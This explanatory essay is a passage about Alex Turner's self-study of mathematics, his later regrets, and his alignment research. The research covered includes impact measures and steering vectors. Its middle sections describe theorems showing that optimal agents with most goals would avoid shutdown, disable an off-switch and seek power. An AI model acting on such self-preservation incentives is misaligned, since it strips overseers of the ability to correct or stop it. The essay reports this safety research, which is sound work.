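In 2018 Turner did nearly every exercise in most of *Linear Algebra Done Right* and every exercise in *Analysis II*. In 2021 he called finishing a textbook, in most cases, "a big waste of time". His attitude to detail also changed. In *Turning Up the Heat* he wrote that "deep understanding comes from sweating it out" and told readers not to wave away bothersome details. A similar insistence on detail stopped him in the chemistry book.

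The later advice is probably better for Turner as he was in 2021, but less clearly better for a beginner. The skills he kept from 2018 were reading and writing proofs, which he learned by doing hundreds of exercises. Rohrer and Pashler's six wasted problems were all of one kind, whereas a good set of linear algebra exercises requires many different arguments. Someone who has never written a proof and studies only the central fifth of a first textbook might not learn the proof skills that Turner kept.

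One reader pointed out that people who skip exercises tend to skip the hardest ones, and that the easier ones they finish may not be the most valuable. Turner suggested doing a random sample, as he had late in the linear algebra book, or using a fixed rule such as doing every fifth exercise, and reading the rest.

The other contradiction concerns gaps in knowledge. In 2018 he defended broad study by arguing that nobody can notice a missing concept. In 2021 he wrote that crucial concepts "pop up everywhere", so a reader who skipped one will find out. But in 2018 he was worried about never having studied a whole field, information theory, while his 2021 examples were force in physics and injectivity in linear algebra, which anyone who continues in those subjects will meet again. Both claims can be true if people sample many fields and finish few books, which is roughly what Scott Garrabrant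 had recommended in MIRI's guide. People can still fail to notice that they lack a concept from a field they never study.

### How readers responded

LessWrong's moderators curated the post. In a later review on the site, one reader wrote that it still affected their behaviour and endorsed every lesson except spaced repetition, which Turner considered the most important. The reviewer had tried several times to make it a habit, each time trying to fix what had gone wrong before, but had never succeeded. Another commenter had used Anki on 362 days of the year, for an average of 19 minutes a day, and thought it well worth the time.

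The experiments on spacing can't settle this disagreement, because a teacher or researcher usually set the schedule, whereas Turner's readers had to keep to a schedule on their own every day for years.

Other readers doubted that the reviews were worth doing even for people who could keep them up. One had used Anki consistently for months while studying full time and found that the material often did not stick, whereas things they had understood deeply stayed with them without reviews. Turner saw no conflict, since he used Anki to practise what he had already understood, and would otherwise lose "all but an echo" of it. Adam Zerner replied that reviews take time that could go to understanding something new, so their value depends on how much a person would forget without them. That seems right, and the amount will differ between people and subjects. Turner's interview shows that he could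 forget a lot.

In the same discussion, Turner mentioned a method he had not yet tried, which was to start from the papers one wants to understand and work backwards to the concepts they require. Zerner had done something similar with the programming language Haskell, starting from practice problems and going back to learn whatever he didn't know. He had kept getting lost, and was now doing better with a book of more than 1,000 pages that began from first principles.

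## Turner's later verdict and what other learners did, 2022 to 2026

Turner's advice of January 2021 was about how to read textbooks. He did not publicly question why he had read so many until 2022, when he finished his doctorate and wrote *Looking back on my alignment PhD*. He reviewed only the last four years of the six-year doctorate, because he thought a list of mistakes from all six would be far too long. The first mistake he described was about his studies.

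### Reading to catch up

Turner had wanted to be more like Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris. They knew a lot about many subjects, such as general relativity, thermodynamics and information theory. So he studied analysis, geometry and topology. He was curious about the answers, but he also felt "in the red" until he knew as much as they did.

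This weakens his 2018 argument for studying ahead of need. Information theory, his example in that argument, was also on his list of what the people he envied knew. So he had a reason to like the argument whether or not it was a good guide to what to read.

He recognised the mistake by summer 2021, and thought he could have done so in 2018 if he had been more honest with himself. One obstacle was that a clear set of prerequisites always gave him something definite to improve, and he would have felt adrift without it. He had come to think that it matters more how a person weighs evidence and decides where to look next when puzzled, but nobody has an ordered course for that. MIRI's guide did offer one for mathematics, which probably made the guide more appealing to someone in his position, even though Soares had warned readers not to grind through it.

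Turner gave another account of the slump that followed his wrist injury. In 2018 he had thought of himself as an "upstart alignment researcher" who was learning a lot and making friends. When he could no longer type, he stopped seeing himself that way and felt that nothing would go as it should. This may have contributed to the slump as much as the forgetting he had blamed in January 2021.

### The picture he did not draw

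In the summer of 2019 at Berkeley, Daniel Filan, another alignment researcher, suggested that Turner put together an end-to-end picture of the alignment problem. The idea made Turner uncomfortable. He did not think he would know where to place each problem, such as the difficulties of an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. It seemed more sensible to him to read more alignment papers and let his views improve naturally.

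By 2022 he considered this "a rationalization, plain and simple". He argued that nobody ever feels ready for such an exercise and that he should have done it anyway. Instead he stayed with problems with well-defined boundaries because proving new theorems felt good. He thought he should have stopped working on impact measures, and on his next subject, power-seeking, much earlier.

By 2019 Turner was mostly writing papers, so textbooks can't have been the main thing that kept him from Filan's exercise. But proving theorems, like working through the reading list, gave him steady progress on something he could finish. A student who gives up textbooks for research can therefore make the same mistake.

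Turner also regretted how he had read other people's work. When a respected person wrote something confusing, he would assume he had misread it and move on. He started to correct this in spring 2022. Soon afterwards, he read that dogs innately salivate at the sight of food, and doubted it, because a dog's genes would then have to contain a way of recognising food. After about eight minutes of searching, he found a lecture by Ivan Pavlov about puppies raised only on milk. They did not salivate when they first saw bread or meat.

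A reader objected that this does not settle the question, because dogs might be born with a tendency to salivate at whatever they take to be food and learn only later what food looks like. Turner replied that he did not think genes could specify a "food" neuron in advance, since such a neuron's meaning depends on its connections to the rest of the brain. The reader still seems right about the experiment. Turner had good reason to check the textbook's claim, but he concluded more from the puppy experiment than it could support.

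### Readers who disagreed

Another reader, who had been through a PhD, thought Turner was being too hard on himself, and that the social mistakes, such as trying to catch up and deferring to others, were mostly normal ways of learning. The reader argued that when a paper confuses students, the students are usually the ones who are wrong. With experience, they become more likely to have found a real error, so they should defer less. If Turner noticed his mistakes only near the end, that was to be expected of someone turning from a student into an independent researcher. The reader worried that newcomers would take the post as advice to do the opposite from the start.

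Turner's reviews support the reader on deference. When he misunderstood the theorem about polynomials of degree five in 2018, the commenters were right. The reader's defence of catching up is weaker. It assumes that alignment must by now have some established knowledge of its own, which newcomers should learn from the people who have it. That is a good reason to read alignment research, but Turner had been catching up on topology. The reader also said little about Filan's exercise, which was a different kind of mistake.

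One commenter felt partly responsible for this kind of pressure. The commenter loved studying science and often used scientific analogies in alignment research, but guessed that an hour of applied mathematics or computer science would have been more useful than an hour of science. Christiano, who knew less science and more computer science, usually already knew the ideas behind the commenter's analogies from mathematics or computing. Soares had learned a lot of physics and told the commenter that it had not helped his research much. The commenter advised young people to lean towards subjects relevant to their goals, but to spend some time on whatever excited them, because people learn what excites them much more efficiently.

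That advice would not help everyone. A third commenter had been obsessed with learning all their life but kept being drawn to subjects like palaeontology and artistic woodworking, even though they had thought for years that they ought to learn linear algebra better. A fixed list of prerequisites might help someone like that.

In the same post, Turner wrote that he was proud of having learned a lot of mathematics, even though he had felt sheepish and insecure at first. He also thought he had become significantly smarter in 2018 and 2019, though he did not say how much of that came from books. When a reader asked what he did when he was stuck, he listed about twenty tactics, which still included asking whether he had the prerequisites. Another was to ask whether the books and papers he was reading were relevant to his goals.

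### What he used the mathematics for

Turner's research between 2018 and 2022 had two main subjects. The first was impact measures. His whitelisting method had penalised changes to objects, but he came to think that an event matters because it changes what someone can achieve. A bomb in an empty desert changes the world without mattering much to anyone. His next method, Attainable Utility Preservation, therefore gives the agent some additional goals, which can be random, and penalises any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

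penalty(a) = average over the goals of |Q(a) − Q(nothing)|

Here Q(a) is how well the agent could do at a goal after taking action a, and Q(nothing) is how well it could do after waiting. If the agent pushes a crate into a corner and can't get it out, it becomes worse at any goal that involves moving the crate. If it disables its off-switch, it becomes better at most goals because it will still be running. The formula penalises both actions, since it counts gains as well as losses. Turner first tested the method in tiny grid worlds. In 2020 he showed that it also works in a larger and more chaotic game, where the agent had to destroy red dots without disturbing fragile green patterns. Nobody had told the agent to avoid the patterns, and the method needed only one additional goal to protect them.

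The second subject was power-seeking. Some researchers had argued informally that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to stay switched on and gather resources, and Turner wanted to prove a version of this. Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown or stay on and settle permanently in any of three states, which makes four possible endings. If a reward function ranks shutdown highest, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for any of the other three endings gives a reward function under which the agent should stay on. If all four endings are equally likely to have the highest reward, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward will stay on in three cases out of four. Turner's theorems extend this kind of symmetry argument to a broad class of environments, including many in which the agent can die or be shut down.

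He also defined the power of a state s:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the most reward an agent can collect from s onwards when each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1. R(s) is the reward for being in s, which Turner subtracts because the agent gets it whatever it does next. E is the average over many possible reward functions, and the fraction in front rescales the result to the range of a single reward. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state in the example has a power of 1/2, the average of a single random reward. A state from which the agent can step directly into any of the other three endings has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three random rewards.

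Turner proved 281 theorems for his thesis, and two of his papers on power-seeking and side effects were selected for short talks at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, before he finished. In 2024 he wrote that in his work on power he had made effective use of the mathematics he had learned. This is the best evidence that his studies were useful, and it fits his remark that he remembered real analysis because he used it. But he used only part of what he had studied, and he might have been able to learn that part when he needed it, as he did when he started on impact measures.

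### Whether the theorems helped

By 2022 Turner thought Attainable Utility Preservation was "pointless" for aligning advanced AI, although he still found it cool that the method worked. He told a reader that any such formula depends on knowing how rewards during training shape what a network learns to do, which researchers did not know.

Another researcher agreed with Turner about impact measures but asked why he wished he had stopped working on power-seeking sooner. Turner replied that he had imagined someone saying, after researchers had solved alignment, that they might have failed without his work on power-seeking, and he did not find this believable. The researcher found it believable because others might use the theorems to design systems with no incentive to seek power. The researcher added that the paper had already been useful. Machine learning specialists at DeepMind often wanted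 to know why an AI might seek power, and the researcher gave them the paper because they took a formal conference paper more seriously than the older informal essay on the subject.

In October 2024 Turner wrote that he sometimes fantasised about retracting the first power-seeking paper because it might mislead people. Its theorems describe optimal policies, which collect as much reward as possible. He had treated reward as the agent's goal, but now thought of it as a signal that changes a network during training. That training need not produce a network that seeks reward or behaves optimally. The proofs are still correct, but we may learn little from them about the systems that companies train.

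More textbooks would probably not have shown him this, because the mistake was in the assumptions he made before he began the mathematics. Filan's exercise might have, because it would have required him to explain how a theorem about optimal behaviour applied to a trained network.

He had similar doubts about impact measures. Between 2018 and 2021, he had expected advanced AI to come from robotics and from agents trained by trial and error in simulated games, but it came from systems that learn language. In 2024 he found it hard to imagine that a robot controlled by such a system would understand that its owner wanted a clean room but still break the vases by taking the request too literally, though it might break them by accident. He thought his method could still be useful for agents built on language models, but that perhaps one could simply ask the agent to check before doing anything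 drastic.

### From proofs to experiments

Turner's thinking began to change in early 2022, when Quintin Pope, another researcher, asked him why neuroscientists do not stimulate the reward centres of their own brains, a temptation that evolution could not have prepared people for. Within days, Turner estimated that the idea had about a 5 per cent chance of leading fairly directly to a solution to alignment. He would once have worked out every detail before exposing himself to criticism, but he decided to publicise it quickly. He and Pope developed shard theory, which holds that people and AI systems have many separate motivations that different situations activate, rather than one fixed goal. The theory drew on psychology and neuroscience, neither of which was a heading in MIRI's guide.

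At the end of 2022, Turner switched to experiments because AI was advancing quickly, he wanted to make a concrete difference, and he was tired of arguing on LessWrong. Andrew Critch, whose essays on graduate school Turner had once recommended, told him that the way to convince people of his ideas was to do something they didn't know how to do.

In January 2023 Turner was studying a small network that guides a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. He recorded the network's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers, with the cheese in the maze and again without it. He subtracted the second list from the first and called the result the cheese vector. When he subtracted this vector from the network's activity as it ran, the mouse largely ignored the cheese. After trying this on only a few mazes, he wrote down a 60 per cent chance that the technique would be important for language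 models. He and his students then changed the output of GPT-2-XL, an early language model from OpenAI, by adding the difference between its activity on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Dozens of papers followed in 2023 and 2024. Turner and a colleague at Google DeepMind also tried to use the method to raise the benchmark scores of Google's Gemini models, but failed.

The basic operation is adding and subtracting vectors, which students learn at the start of a linear algebra course. Turner needed to know how to work with neural networks and to think of trying this operation on them, far more than he needed the later chapters of Axler or anything in Tao's second volume.

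After a postdoctoral position at CHAI, Turner joined Google DeepMind as a research scientist in 2023. He left in 2026. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he explained that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for any lawful government purpose, without binding limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He had spent months trying to prevent this, and had sent a 25-page proposal for oversight directly to the company's chief executive. In 2022 he had regretted deferring too much to high-status people, and by this time he evidently did so much less. He also wrote in the essay that he was unemployed and had turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team. Kanchwala, in *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (2026), dates the essay to 15 July 2026. By spring 2026 Turner had also mostly stopped using LessWrong, where he had posted his reviews, according to his profile there.

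### How newcomers start now

MIRI also moved away from the research programme behind its guide. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy work and public communication ahead of technical research. A newcomer who works through the guide today is therefore preparing for research that MIRI no longer prioritises.

Since 2023, Turner has introduced people to the field in a very different way, as a mentor in MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with experienced ones. His MATS mentor profile, *Alex Turner*, lists the results of his past groups, which are nearly all experiments on neural networks. In one later project, his students studied how to remove a dangerous ability from a language model. The usual methods only suppress the ability, and a little retraining brings it back. The students found that the ability was much harder to restore if they suppressed it and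 then trained a fresh network to imitate the altered model.

*Team Shard* invited applications for summer 2026, while Turner was still at Google. Turner and Alex Cloud, a former student who had become his co-mentor, each met every student for about 45 minutes a week. These students got regular help from people working on the same problem, whereas Turner had relied on TheMajor and commenters for corrections.

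Turner and Cloud also quote former students on what they gained. One learned to design, code and run experiments efficiently, and to write well. Another learned how to make progress when everyone in the room is uncertain, which is close to what Turner thought he had avoided in 2019. None of the quoted students mentions textbooks or mathematics. Cloud and another student later took jobs at Anthropic, and one of the earliest students, Lisa Thiergart, became a research lead at MIRI.

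These successes show that people can now enter alignment through a supervised project, but they are the ones two mentors chose to advertise. MATS also selects its participants, so many of them probably had a good background already. It is unclear from these examples how much mathematics the participants knew when they arrived, or how the same project would have gone for someone who had only just begun to program.

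Accounts by people who studied alone have a similar weakness, because people who gave up after two chapters of Halmos are less likely to write about it, and those who finished can't know what they would otherwise have done with the same months. The accounts are more useful for finding out where people got stuck, and what they later wished they had skipped, than for deciding whether a beginner should start with a textbook or a project. Turner's reviews and advice did influence what other people read. Some followed his route closely. One learner began with set theory because Soares and Turner had, and David Udell published notes on the same books in 2023. Another had a grant and combined mathematics with machine learning. In 2026 a reading group still included Turner's 2021 advice in its list.
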